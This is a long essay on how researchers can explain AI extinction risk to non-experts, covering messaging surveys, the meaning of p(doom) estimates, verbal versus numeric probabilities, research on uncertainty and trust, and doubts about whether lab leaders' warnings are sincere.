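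In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that talking about extinction is the wrong way to mobilise people. The four work at the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI, at the campaign agency Blue State and at a think tank, so they are interested in what gets people to sign petitions and contact representatives. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18 on six themes, and asked which in each set would make them most and least likely to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk came last overall.

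This method ranks messages against one another but doesn't show how much any of them would move people to act, because nobody in the survey actually had to sign anything or contact anyone. Some messages about catastrophic risk also did better than the paper's title suggests. Weapons of mass destruction, a separate theme, did moderately well, and a plague made with AI's help could be as catastrophic as a loss of control. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected them with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

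Trippenbach and colleagues explain extinction's poor showing in the survey partly by people's tendency to defend themselves against reminders of death, but concede that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Fear-appeal research gives their explanation little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested several of the same theory's predictions about messages that mention death and found support for none of them. The claim that such messages struggle to get attention has also held up poorly, since Coxon's post spread less than a year after the survey.

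They also argue that people underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios in which AI accelerates rapidly feel unrealistic. Their most plausible explanation is that extinction by AI is too remote from anyone's experience. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome that remoteness for two other subjects. Participants wrote a story with an AI system about how cuts to science funding, or a cyberattack on satellites, would affect their own lives. Compared with reading an expert's story, this made the issue feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Support for related policies rose by 0.54 in the satellite experiment but only 0.16 in the science funding one. Making a danger feel personal therefore doesn't reliably change what people want done about it, and none of these experiments concerned extinction.

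Trippenbach and colleagues want action on jobs and children to lead to safety testing, audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They accept that the action might go no further than parental controls for chatbots. Starting with jobs is a reasonable bet for a campaigner who is sincerely concerned about them. But if a researcher fears extinction and their aunt asks about it, they would mislead her by talking about jobs instead.

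## How can so uncertain a probability be stated clearly?

Suppose a researcher tells the aunt there is "about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years." She knows percentages from weather forecasts and medicine leaflets, which rely on counts of past cases. The researcher has no such count, so the 10% must mean something else, and researchers who give such numbers don't all mean the same thing by them.

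### What "10%" can mean

Some researchers mean a personal degree of belief when they give a probability. Hubinger did, since he put "I personally think" before his figure of more than 10%. Theorists define this kind of probability by the gambles a person would accept, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, so a researcher can instead compare extinction with drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. If the two seem equally likely, the researcher's probability of extinction is 10%.

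Other researchers are passing on what colleagues think. Someone who says "5 or 10%" may be remembering survey medians rather than giving a figure they worked out themselves. It is hard to tell whether Hinton was giving his own estimate when he endorsed 10% on the BBC, because he added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*).

A third group uses the number to say that they don't know. According to Axios, 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology" inside a lab. Used this way, it means roughly that a catastrophe is too likely to ignore and that the speaker can't give a better estimate.

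Members of the public do something similar with 50%. Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin (1999) looked at surveys that asked people for the probability of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. Suspiciously many people answered 50. Some of them apparently used "fifty-fifty" to mean they had no idea, because the cluster disappeared when the researchers offered a list of answers. So if the aunt says "I'd have guessed fifty-fifty", it's worth asking whether she thinks extinction is as likely as not or just doesn't know.

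Scientific American's *The Problem with Failing to Admit We Don't Know* uses a coin toss to show why chance and ignorance are easy to confuse. The writer asks people for the chance of heads before tossing a coin, and they answer 50–50. They give the same answer after the writer has tossed the coin, looked at it and hidden it, though the result is now fixed and the number describes only their ignorance. Much of the uncertainty about AI resembles the hidden coin. Whether today's training methods would work on a superintelligence may already have a definite answer that nobody knows. The rest depends on what governments and companies decide to do, so a 10% estimate also includes a guess about their behaviour.

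Even a well-defined estimate can change as people repeat it. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's words correctly but then describes them as a chance that AI destroys us by 2030. The mistake is easy to make because "within the next decade" sounds like "by the end of the decade", the phrase Coxon had used a day earlier. Her table of extinction estimates also includes Amodei's 10 to 25%, which referred to something going wrong on the scale of civilisation. "Everyone dead by the end of 2036" is blunt, but it makes both mistakes less likely.

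### Ten per cent over ten years

The period matters because risk accumulates. If the risk is the same every year, and *r* is the chance of extinction in any one year, humanity survives ten years with probability (1 − *r*)^10. For a total risk of 10%, that has to equal 0.9, so:

*r* = 1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% a year

The same yearly risk adds up to about 15% over the fifteen years that a parent may care about most, and about 54% by 2100. A 10% risk over the four years to 2030 would require a yearly risk of about 2.6%, two and a half times as high.

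Few researchers think the risk is constant. Someone might expect almost no danger until a company builds a superintelligence, great danger for a year or two, and very little after that if people survive. That person might put the risk at 10% by 2036 and 12% by 2100. Two researchers who agree about the next ten years can therefore disagree widely about the rest of the century.

### Where a number like this comes from

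Researchers who estimate the probability usually split the question into steps, guess how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened, and multiply those guesses together. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Step | Low guesses | Middle guesses | High guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone builds a superintelligence by the end of 2036 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| If so, people lose control of it | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
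| If so, it kills everyone by the same date | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| All three happen | about 2% | 10% | about 34% |

No guess differs from the middle one by more than 0.3, and a sensible person could defend any of them. Yet the highest result is nearly 19 times the lowest, because the differences compound when the guesses are multiplied. Two colleagues who say 2% and 34% may disagree only moderately about each step.

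The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made a serious estimate of this kind, with six steps, for the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. His final figure was over 10%, and reviewers who used the same steps came up with different probabilities, according to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*

Chains like this can bias an estimate in either direction. They leave out every other route to catastrophe, such as an engineered plague, so the total can be too low. Splitting an argument into more steps also tends to lower the answer, because people rarely give a probability close to 1 to a step they have been asked to doubt. But a vivid story about the last step can lead someone to overestimate the probability of the earlier ones.

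Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, objects to reducing the result to one figure. He calculates a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AGI, but argues that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole spread. The table shows a milder version of this problem. A researcher who considers the three columns equally plausible should put the overall chance at about 15%, because the high column pulls the average up, even though two of the three columns give 10% or less. That average is still the right figure for someone deciding whether to accept the risk, but the three columns are more informative for someone who wants to know how the researcher sees the world.

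### Is it like boarding a plane?

Much of the press explained Hubinger's 10% figure by comparing it to flying. Almost nobody would board an aircraft with a one-in-ten chance of crashing, so the comparison with Boeing's head of safety makes a listener feel how large the risk is. It also conveys the complaint that nobody asked the public whether to take that risk.

The comparison misleads people about the evidence. Shendruk points out that the odds of dying in a plane crash rest on more than a century of safety data, while extinction by AI has no such record. Airlines now make roughly 40 million flights a year, so a one-in-ten risk per flight would mean about 11,000 crashes a day, and anyone could check the claim within a day. A 10% chance of a single event can't be checked that way because there are no repeated outcomes to count.

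Weak evidence doesn't make the aircraft safe to board, though. If the engineers of an entirely new kind of plane put the chance of a crash at 10% because they had no idea how it would behave in the air, most passengers would get off at least as quickly as if the engineers had measured the 10%. So the comparison is misleading about how much researchers know, but fairly sound about how a cautious person would react to that uncertainty.

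The airplane comparison also understates what could be lost by stopping. A passenger who gets off loses a trip, while a world that stops developing AI could lose medical treatments that would have saved lives. And one country that stops may only be leaving the work to another. A researcher who uses the comparison should mention these differences.

Ordinary mortality is a less loaded comparison for conveying the size of the risk alone. A yearly risk of 1.05% is roughly the chance that an American aged about 60 dies of any cause in a given year. But the AI risk would apply equally to the aunt's grandchildren, and to everyone at once, so she may find it less tolerable than the comparison first suggests.

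### What people hear in "unlikely"

A researcher who distrusts numbers can use words, but listeners interpret the same words as different probabilities. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped found the profession of intelligence analysis, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what probability they'd had in mind. According to Issues in Science and Technology, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

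Climate scientists tried to solve the problem by defining their terms. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked people what probability such terms conveyed in sentences from its reports. The vast majority put "very likely" at around 70%, and only a small minority put it above 90%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. In samples from 24 countries, people generally read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50% than the scientists intended. Printing the numerical range beside the words helped, doubling the share of readers who understood the most extreme terms as defined. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to pair words with ranges, and to let scientists narrow a range when they had the data to do so.

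If people treat talk about AI the same way, a sceptic who says "very unlikely" and means one in a thousand may leave the aunt thinking the chance is one in ten or one in five. The IPCC's official definition of "unlikely" doesn't help either, because it covers anything below 33%. A researcher who puts extinction at 30% and one who puts it at 0.1% could both use the word correctly.

"Unlikely" also conveys scepticism. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, participants read forecasts containing either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility", and took both to mean a chance of around 20%. But 97% of those who read "unlikely" completed the sentence with a reason the event wouldn't happen, compared with 20% of those who read "a small possibility". When the speaker was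 a scientist at a round table, 48% thought "unlikely" signalled disagreement with the others, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

Saying "unlikely" draws a listener's attention to reasons for calm, while saying "there's a small chance" draws it to reasons for worry, though the researcher may intend neither effect. The wording may have less effect on how concerned the listener feels. When Juanchich and colleagues compared four wordings of the same warming forecast, people were about equally concerned whichever one they read.

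A plain number avoids most of the ambiguity of words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested words, numbers and the two together on 1,202 people. Both formats with numbers conveyed the intended probability better than words alone and produced fewer answers of 50%. Adding words to the number gave no further benefit.

### Ranges and caveats

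Researchers sometimes fear that admitting how rough a number is will make people distrust it. The best-known test of this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). In its first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperature. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. A second group also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

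The vague sentence reduced trust more than the range did. Across the four online experiments, which had 4,249 participants, the vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in its source by 0.21. The range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 and had no detectable effect on trust in the source. Adding only "estimated" or "around" didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't recognize the word as a sign of uncertainty. The team then tested a range in a live BBC News article, which gave the unemployment rate as 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". The 1,531 readers who answered trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much with the range as without it.

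*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for COVID-19 statistics, based on 10,519 people. Giving a range slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in its source.

All of these were measured facts about the present or the past. A range of 2% to 34% for the end of the world reflects disagreement over assumptions, so more sampling would not narrow it. When van der Bles and colleagues doubled the width of the unemployment range, people hardly reacted, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that a wide range may not be much worse than a narrow one. But the result may equally show that readers had no sense of what counts as wide, and most people would notice that 34% is a lot more than 2%.

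### Saying that experts disagree

*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications describing 68 experiments. It sorts the messages tested by whether scientists admitted a gap in knowledge, gave a range or probability, said that future research could change the conclusions, or reported that experts or studies conflicted. Giving a range or probability never had a negative effect on the audience. Most of the negative effects came from reports of conflict, which never had a positive effect.

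This finding matters to anyone who has to explain AI risk, because experts plainly disagree about it. "Negative" in the review means that people believed the message less, found it less credible or were less willing to follow its advice. If an aunt hears that AI could kill everyone, then hears that many experts doubt it, and ends up less convinced, she has understood the situation. The effect would be a problem only for a researcher who wanted to convince her.

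The effects also look small. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, pooled 43 articles and found that mentioning disagreement shifted attitudes by −0.12 standard deviations, with no effect on credibility. Giving ranges or probabilities shifted attitudes by −0.15, which contradicts the earlier review's favorable conclusion about them. We can't infer much from either result about private conversations, in which a listener can ask what the experts disagree about. Gustafson and Rice deliberately excluded such conversations.

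### The question shapes the number

The public's estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. When Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance of extinction by 2100, the median answer was 15%, the mean was 26%, and about 13% of respondents gave exactly zero. In an earlier survey, the organisation offered a scale of phrases instead, and 66% chose "not at all likely".

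These results are hard to reconcile. If 66% of people considered extinction "not at all likely", at least 16% of the public must hold that opinion and also put the probability at 15% or more. The two questions weren't identical, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But many people probably have no figure in mind until someone asks for one, and then pick something that looks reasonable on the scale they are given. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who answer in percentages may not fully understand what the percentages imply.

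The nearly millionfold gap between college graduates' estimates arose in a similar way, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked some of them for percentages and others for odds. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, which presents the institute's 2022 tournament for experts and superforecasters, a reader asked whether the question format might have distorted the experts' figures too. A staff member replied that the effect on both groups was probably smaller, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. The reader answered that an effect that large could shrink a great deal and still matter.

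That exchange should worry researchers who are sure of their own 10% estimate. They can check a figure by putting it in another form and seeing if it still seems right. Someone who is comfortable with "0.1%" but not with "one in a thousand", or with eight million expected deaths, hasn't settled on an estimate yet.

### The case against giving a number

Some critics think researchers should stop giving these numbers. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" and says that averaging many experts' hunches produces another hunch. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Jake Gold (2026), who builds AI infrastructure, argues that most non-technical people who hear "10%" from a head of alignment science will take it for an expert estimate, even though no field has a record of predicting such things. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue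 that governments should not base policy on these probabilities. In the subtitle of *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they accuse forecasters of laundering speculation through "pseudo-quantification".

The institute's tournament gives them some support. Experts and superforecasters spent months arguing about the risks, with money offered for persuading others, but hardly anyone changed their mind. Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear war. If the estimates rested mainly on evidence about AI, one would expect the debate to have narrowed the gap and the AI estimates to be less closely related to views on nuclear weapons. A person's general outlook seems to account for part of their estimate.

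Harford objects instead that a forecast can be accurate and still useless. He retells a story about planners at a large maker of mainframe computers, who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked what form the computers would take. Even a perfect forecast of demand would not have shown them that laptops and games consoles were coming. Similarly, an aunt who hears only that the risk is 10% doesn't learn how a catastrophe could happen or what might prevent it.

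He also describes a way to make forecasting more accountable. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who identified superforecasters, is part of a project that uses AI systems to forecast AI-caused disasters, from those that kill a thousand people to those that kill a tenth of humanity. Forecasts of the smaller disasters can be checked, and a forecaster who gets those wrong deserves less trust about the larger ones. So far, the systems' estimates of the chance that AI kills about a billion people are under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

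### The case for giving one

The best argument for giving a number is that people who don't get one make one up. In October 2005, when bird flu was spreading, researchers asked a group of public health experts how likely the virus was to start passing efficiently between humans within three years. Most said around 10%. A second group, technology experts at the same pandemic-planning meeting, gave higher figures. The press coverage never mentioned the 10%, and an article in Issues in Science and Technology suggests that the technology experts had seen how worried the health experts were and assumed that the probability must be high. The health experts were worried because the disease would have killed about 15% of those infected, which made even a 10% chance alarming.

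If a niece looks grave and tells her aunt that "nobody can put a number on it", the aunt is in the same position as the technology experts. She may conclude that her niece thinks disaster is probable. A cheerful sceptic who refuses to give a figure could mislead her in the opposite direction.

If nobody can estimate the risk, sceptics can't say that it is negligible either. A person who dismisses every estimate as meaningless but acts as if the risk were zero is relying on an estimate too. Narayanan and Kapoor are arguing about what should guide governments, which can demand a higher standard of evidence than someone who wants to know what a researcher thinks. Gold's point about borrowed authority is harder to answer, but a researcher can address most of it by saying that the figure is a personal judgement and not a measurement.

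Some researchers have no number, and they shouldn't invent one. They can fully answer "are you worried?" without a percentage, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) does in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* He writes that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He calls himself "far too uncertain" to persuade anyone of a particular position, but thinks the stakes justify having many people work on the question.

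Most people who are deeply uncertain about a probability can still rule out some numbers. A researcher who can't choose between 1% and 30% may be quite sure that the answer isn't one in a million or 99%. Saying so is more informative than refusing to answer, and it doesn't overstate what the researcher knows.

### One estimate in four formats

A researcher who has to answer the aunt might hold the middle guesses in the table of steps and think the low and high ones possible but less plausible.

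| Format | What the researcher could say | What it conveys well | How the aunt could misunderstand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single number | "About 10% by the end of 2036." | How likely the researcher thinks it is | She takes it for a measured rate, like the odds of a plane crash |
| Range | "Somewhere between 2% and 34%." | How rough the estimate is | She remembers whichever end suits her, or thinks it is the spread of expert opinion |
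| Words | "Unlikely, but a real possibility." | That the researcher expects survival and is still concerned | She hears anything from 1% to 40% |
| Conditional statement | "If someone builds a superintelligence by then, I'd say one in five that it kills everyone. I think there's an even chance that someone will." | What the danger depends on | She forgets the "if" and remembers one in five |

If the aim is for the aunt to end up with roughly the researcher's own estimate, experiments suggest that words alone work worst and a single number works best. But a single number hides how easily the estimate could have been different. A range shows this with little loss of trust, though Gustafson and Rice cite evidence from climate change and gun control that people interpret ranges to fit their existing views. The range also needs a best guess inside it, because the aunt may otherwise settle on the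 midpoint, 18%, which is nearly double what the researcher believes.

None of these experiments tested conditional statements. Unlike a bare 10%, though, a conditional statement lets the aunt dispute one part of the estimate and keep the rest. If she doubts that anyone will build a superintelligence so soon, she can lower that probability, and if she reads next year that a company is close to building one, she can raise it.

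The formats can also be combined into answers that take about ten seconds to say. A researcher might say, "My guess is about 10% by the end of 2036, but I could see it being 2% or 30%, mostly because I don't know whether anyone will have built a superintelligence by then." A sceptic can use the same pattern for a much lower figure, as in "about one in a thousand, and I'd be surprised if it were more than one in a hundred, because I don't think these systems will be able to run without us."

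## What makes people trust or distrust the person answering?

The aunt could hear the same ten-second answer from a professor, a frontier lab employee and a campaigner, and believe only one of them. Americans have little trust in the people who run the labs. In September's Quinnipiac University Poll, 45% said they had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% answered "not so much", 21% had some trust and 3% had a lot.

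Public trust in scientists is moderately high. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and no country's average was low. Some 57% thought most scientists were honest, while 11% thought they were dishonest. People rated scientists' competence highest, at 4.02, followed by integrity at 3.58, concern for the public at 3.55 and openness to feedback at 3.33. The German surveys in *An anchor in troubled times* found a similar gap in November 2020, when 71% agreed that scientists' expertise was a reason to trust them but only 45% said the same of their working in the public interest. An AI researcher will therefore seldom need to prove their expertise to a member of the public, who is more likely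 to wonder whose interests the researcher serves.

The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because Quinnipiac asked about company bosses, while Cologna and colleagues asked about scientists in general. Their questionnaire described scientists as people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things", which may not make respondents think of machine-learning engineers. Pollsters seldom ask about AI researchers as a group, and *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* warns against assuming that all scientific occupations are alike. This is a guess, but people may give an AI professor the benefit of the doubt they give scientists, and treat an OpenAI employee with the suspicion they feel towards the company's chief executive.

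### Sincere but not trusted

About half of the 2,064 adults in Politico's September poll thought AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important. Landymore shortens this to "a marketing stunt", which sounds more cynical. About a quarter of the sample seems to have chosen neither answer.

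Believing that someone is sincere is different from trusting them. If half of Americans think the leaders mean what they say and only 24% have at least some trust in them, then at least a quarter think the leaders are sincere but don't trust them. People can believe a warning about a danger without trusting the person who gives it to keep them safe.

People who try to reassure the public also face distrust. A polling memo from Blue Rose Research (2026) describes voters as suspicious of government and technology leaders who say everything is fine.

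### Are the warnings marketing?

In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that the warnings advertise AI, whether or not anyone intends them to. He says the most valuable companies in history need to sell the most powerful technology in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a product that could wipe us out. If it could end civilisation, people will assume it can also handle office work. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering selling shares to the public at valuations of around a trillion dollars. Coxon had written that his warning was "not a marketing stunt", and Serazio replies that a warning can be true and also work as marketing.

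This argument is hard to refute because it doesn't depend on what anyone intends, but for the same reason it can't help the aunt decide whether the warning is true. A warning that a drain cleaner can blind you also suggests that the cleaner is strong. Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt that talk of extinction helps sell AI. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency, so companies that pay for airtime seem to prefer a different message.

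Companies have reasons both to raise the alarm and to play the danger down.

| | Why a company might warn | Why it might play the danger down |
|---|---|---|
| Share sales | A dangerous technology sounds valuable, and investors find it harder to sue over a risk the company disclosed | Investors may fear bans, lawsuits or a slowdown |
| Regulation | Strict rules can burden small rivals more than large firms | Alarm invites rules that delay the company's own releases |
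| Recruitment | Some people want to work on the most important technology in the world, or on making it safe | Others stay away, and worried staff resign |

The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, argued around the end of 2024 that if talk of extinction were good for business, more bosses would talk about it. Among the current heads of the largest technology companies, he found only Elon Musk saying outright that AI could end humanity. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. The heads of the labs had also become more cheerful as their companies grew. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. By November 2023 he was saying he didn't think we would all go extinct.

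That is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about the labs. Nvidia already had more orders than it could fill and had little to gain from frightening anyone, but a new lab looking for money and staff might have gained a lot. One commenter thought Altman's record fitted this exactly, because he talked about danger while OpenAI needed support and offered reassurance once safety became expensive. The journalist largely accepted that this may have happened, but guessed that Altman had believed his own warning in 2015.

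According to Landymore, Amodei called on the leading American companies in September 2026 to cooperate in slowing AI development, and Musk and Altman endorsed the idea. Asking for slower growth just before selling shares would be strange if the only aim were a high share price. But a slowdown that applies to everyone also protects whoever is ahead, so a cynic could still see the proposal as self-interested.

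### What a warning costs

What people give up to warn others is better evidence of their sincerity than their employer's incentives are. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to promise never to criticise the company. That is hard to explain as marketing, because he expected the refusal to cost him shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

Suppose a listener thinks an employee's warning is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. Suppose also that 20% of sincere employees would resign over the danger, but only 1% of strategic ones. These numbers are invented, but they show how the evidence works. If the employee resigns, the chance that they are sincere is

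0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 95%

and if they stay, it is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 45%

So resigning is strong evidence of sincerity, but staying is hardly any evidence against it, because most sincere people keep their jobs too.

Personal sacrifice makes a warning more credible only if the sacrifice is real. An AI researcher who resigns but can easily get another well-paid job gives up less than it seems, and a resignation that goes viral can start a career. People have also made great sacrifices for false beliefs, so someone who gives up a lot to warn the public may still be wrong.

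Listeners can also look for signs that are easier to check. The Obsolete Newsletter suggests that what founders said a decade ago is probably close to what they thought, since they had much less to protect. Listeners can also check whether someone tells investors the same thing as voters, and whether they say things that embarrass their employer. For example, Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which is unlikely to be something a company would advertise.

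Academics and campaigners have incentives too. A professor who raises the alarm can gain grants and invitations, and an organisation that exists to prevent extinction will find it hard to raise money if its donors stop worrying. A sceptical professor may have a consulting contract with an AI company. Members of the public can reasonably ask any of them who pays for their work.

### "Then why do you build it?"

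Axios calls this the obvious response to a company that says its future products could be vastly more powerful. An employee who warns the aunt about extinction should expect to hear it from her.

People hold it against a speaker when their conduct seems inconsistent with their warning, even though the warning may be true, as it is when a smoker says cigarettes cause cancer. In experiments by Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016), people found a climate researcher less credible, and were less willing to follow advice on saving energy, if they had read that the researcher used a lot of energy at home or flew often. A 2019 follow-up found that the researcher could regain much of the lost credibility by cutting their own emissions. A lab employee probably has a harder time, since one scientist's flights barely affect the climate but a good engineer may noticeably speed up a lab.

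The usual reply is that somebody else will build it anyway. Coxon said his colleagues reason this way, and when Hinton left Google he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have careful companies at the frontier.

That could be true, but it depends on numbers that people rarely mention. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company gets to superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company that joins the race with a one-in-three chance of winning lowers the overall risk from 20% to about 17%. But if the extra competition makes everyone hurry and adds five percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the total rises to about 22%, and the careful company should have stayed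 out. Every lab can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Someone who gives this reply ought to want a rule that stops all the companies at once, and the aunt can ask whether they have ever said they want one.

Others reply that they work on safety, not on making models more powerful. This is a good answer if the company would not otherwise do the work, but the two kinds of work are hard to separate. Training models on human ratings began partly as safety research, then helped make ChatGPT pleasant enough for millions of people to use. Not everyone at a lab can give this answer, since some, like Coxon, were hired to train models.

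A third reply is that the benefits are worth the risk, because AI could cure diseases that kill people every day. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could prevent all of those deaths, which is an extremely generous assumption, each year of delay would mean 60 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths. On these figures, a delay that removed the whole risk would be justified for up to 13 years, even if we ignore all future generations. A delay that lowered the risk by only one percentage point would be justified for a little over a year. The argument therefore depends on how much a delay would reduce the risk, which people can reasonably disagree about. It also ignores whether people have consented to the risk.

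Some employees say they can do more good inside the company, as Nanda argued about internal memos. Outsiders can't check this, and the best evidence for it is often confidential. The claim is more convincing when the employee can name a decision that went differently because they were there.

An employee who puts the risk at 0.1% has a much easier time, because "I don't think it will kill us" is a complete answer. But they may then have to explain why their chief executive's estimate is a hundred times higher.

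Many people also stay for the salary, the colleagues and the pleasure of the work. Hinton used to answer the question by paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the first atomic bomb and said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. This doesn't justify the work, but it probably describes many careers more accurately than the arithmetic above.

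Disclosing an interest doesn't remove its influence. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it. A lab employee whose aunt asks about AI risk should still tell her about their shares, since she would want to know, but shouldn't feel freer to slant the answer afterwards.

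How people react when a researcher admits a personal motive may depend on what they already think of the subject. In an experiment in *When research is me-search*, people read about a researcher studying veganism who either was or wasn't personally affected by the subject. Being personally affected made readers who liked veganism trust the researcher more and readers who disliked it trust the researcher less. "I took this job because I'm frightened of AI" could likewise sound like commitment to someone already worried about AI and like bias to a sceptic.

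### Sounding too sure

People put less trust in scientists who seem arrogant. *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists* (Koetke, Schumann and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies with 2,034 Americans. In one study, 317 people read an article about an invented scientist who was researching treatments for long COVID. In one version, a colleague said she was "not afraid to admit when she doesn't yet know something". In another, the colleague said she was "not afraid to assert what she knows". A third version included no such comment.

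On a seven-point scale, readers rated Moore's trustworthiness at 6.43 when Moore was humble, 6.17 when neutral and 5.62 when assertive. Seeming arrogant lowered trust about twice as much as seeming humble raised it, and the gain from humility was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. An experiment with an invented psychologist also found that the loss from arrogance was larger than the gain from humility. In another, about a climate scientist who recommended eating more plants, 36% of readers asked for more information when she seemed humble, compared with 21% when she didn't.

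In these experiments, a journalist or a colleague vouched for the scientist, but a researcher asked about risk at dinner will have no one to do that. So the fifth study showed 679 people interviews in which a scientist discussed the benefits of a break from social media and tried to show humility in their own words. Some interviews stressed the limits of the scientist's methods or results. In another, the scientist showed personal humility, for example by admitting that their original predictions had been wrong.

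| What the scientist did | Trust in the scientist (1 to 7) | Belief in the research |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 6.05 | 5.39 |
| Admitted personal limits, such as wrong predictions | 6.17 | 5.32 |
| Described the limits of the methods | 6.15 | 5.02 |
| Described the limits of the results | 6.28 | 4.89 |

The differences in trust were not statistically significant, perhaps because trust was already near the top of the scale. Describing the study's limits made people believe the research less. Koetke and colleagues call this a backfire, but people should believe a study a bit less after hearing that it has serious weaknesses.

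For a university researcher, the practical lesson is mostly to avoid sounding arrogant, because listeners probably assume scientists are fairly humble until they show otherwise. This applies equally to a professor who calls extinction a fairy tale and one who calls it inevitable. A lab employee may start with much less trust than Moore did, so modest language may help more, but it won't answer doubts about who pays them. A campaigner has the most trouble here because slogans leave out the caveats that an honest conversation would include.

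### Asking for a policy

The public seems fairly comfortable with scientists saying what governments should do, though many scientists fear that they will lose credibility by doing so. In the survey by Cologna and colleagues, 83% agreed that scientists should communicate with the public about science, and only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies.

In the best-known experiment, *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* (Kotcher, Myers and colleagues, 2017), 1,235 Americans saw a Facebook post by an invented climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, described the risks of climate change, weighed up several policies, called for action in general, or backed a particular policy. His credibility suffered only when he called for more nuclear power stations, not when he called for limits on carbon dioxide from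 coal plants. *Advocacy*, a 2025 study based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, gives much the same account of the evidence, but adds that scientists can also lose credibility with their colleagues, who are the ones able to judge their work.

This suggests that listeners object to particular policies more than to advocacy itself. A professor who tells an audience that AI companies should meet independent safety standards probably risks little, because 86% of Americans support the idea. Calling for a complete halt is more like the nuclear post, because far fewer people agree with it. The professor can expect some resistance, but that isn't a reason to hide the opinion from someone who asks. It also helps to separate the opinion from the forecast. *Controversy matters* describes a scale, proposed by the climate scientist Simon Donner, that runs from objective statements to ones full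 of value judgements. "I think the risk is 10%" belongs near the objective end, and "so Congress should ban it" near the other.

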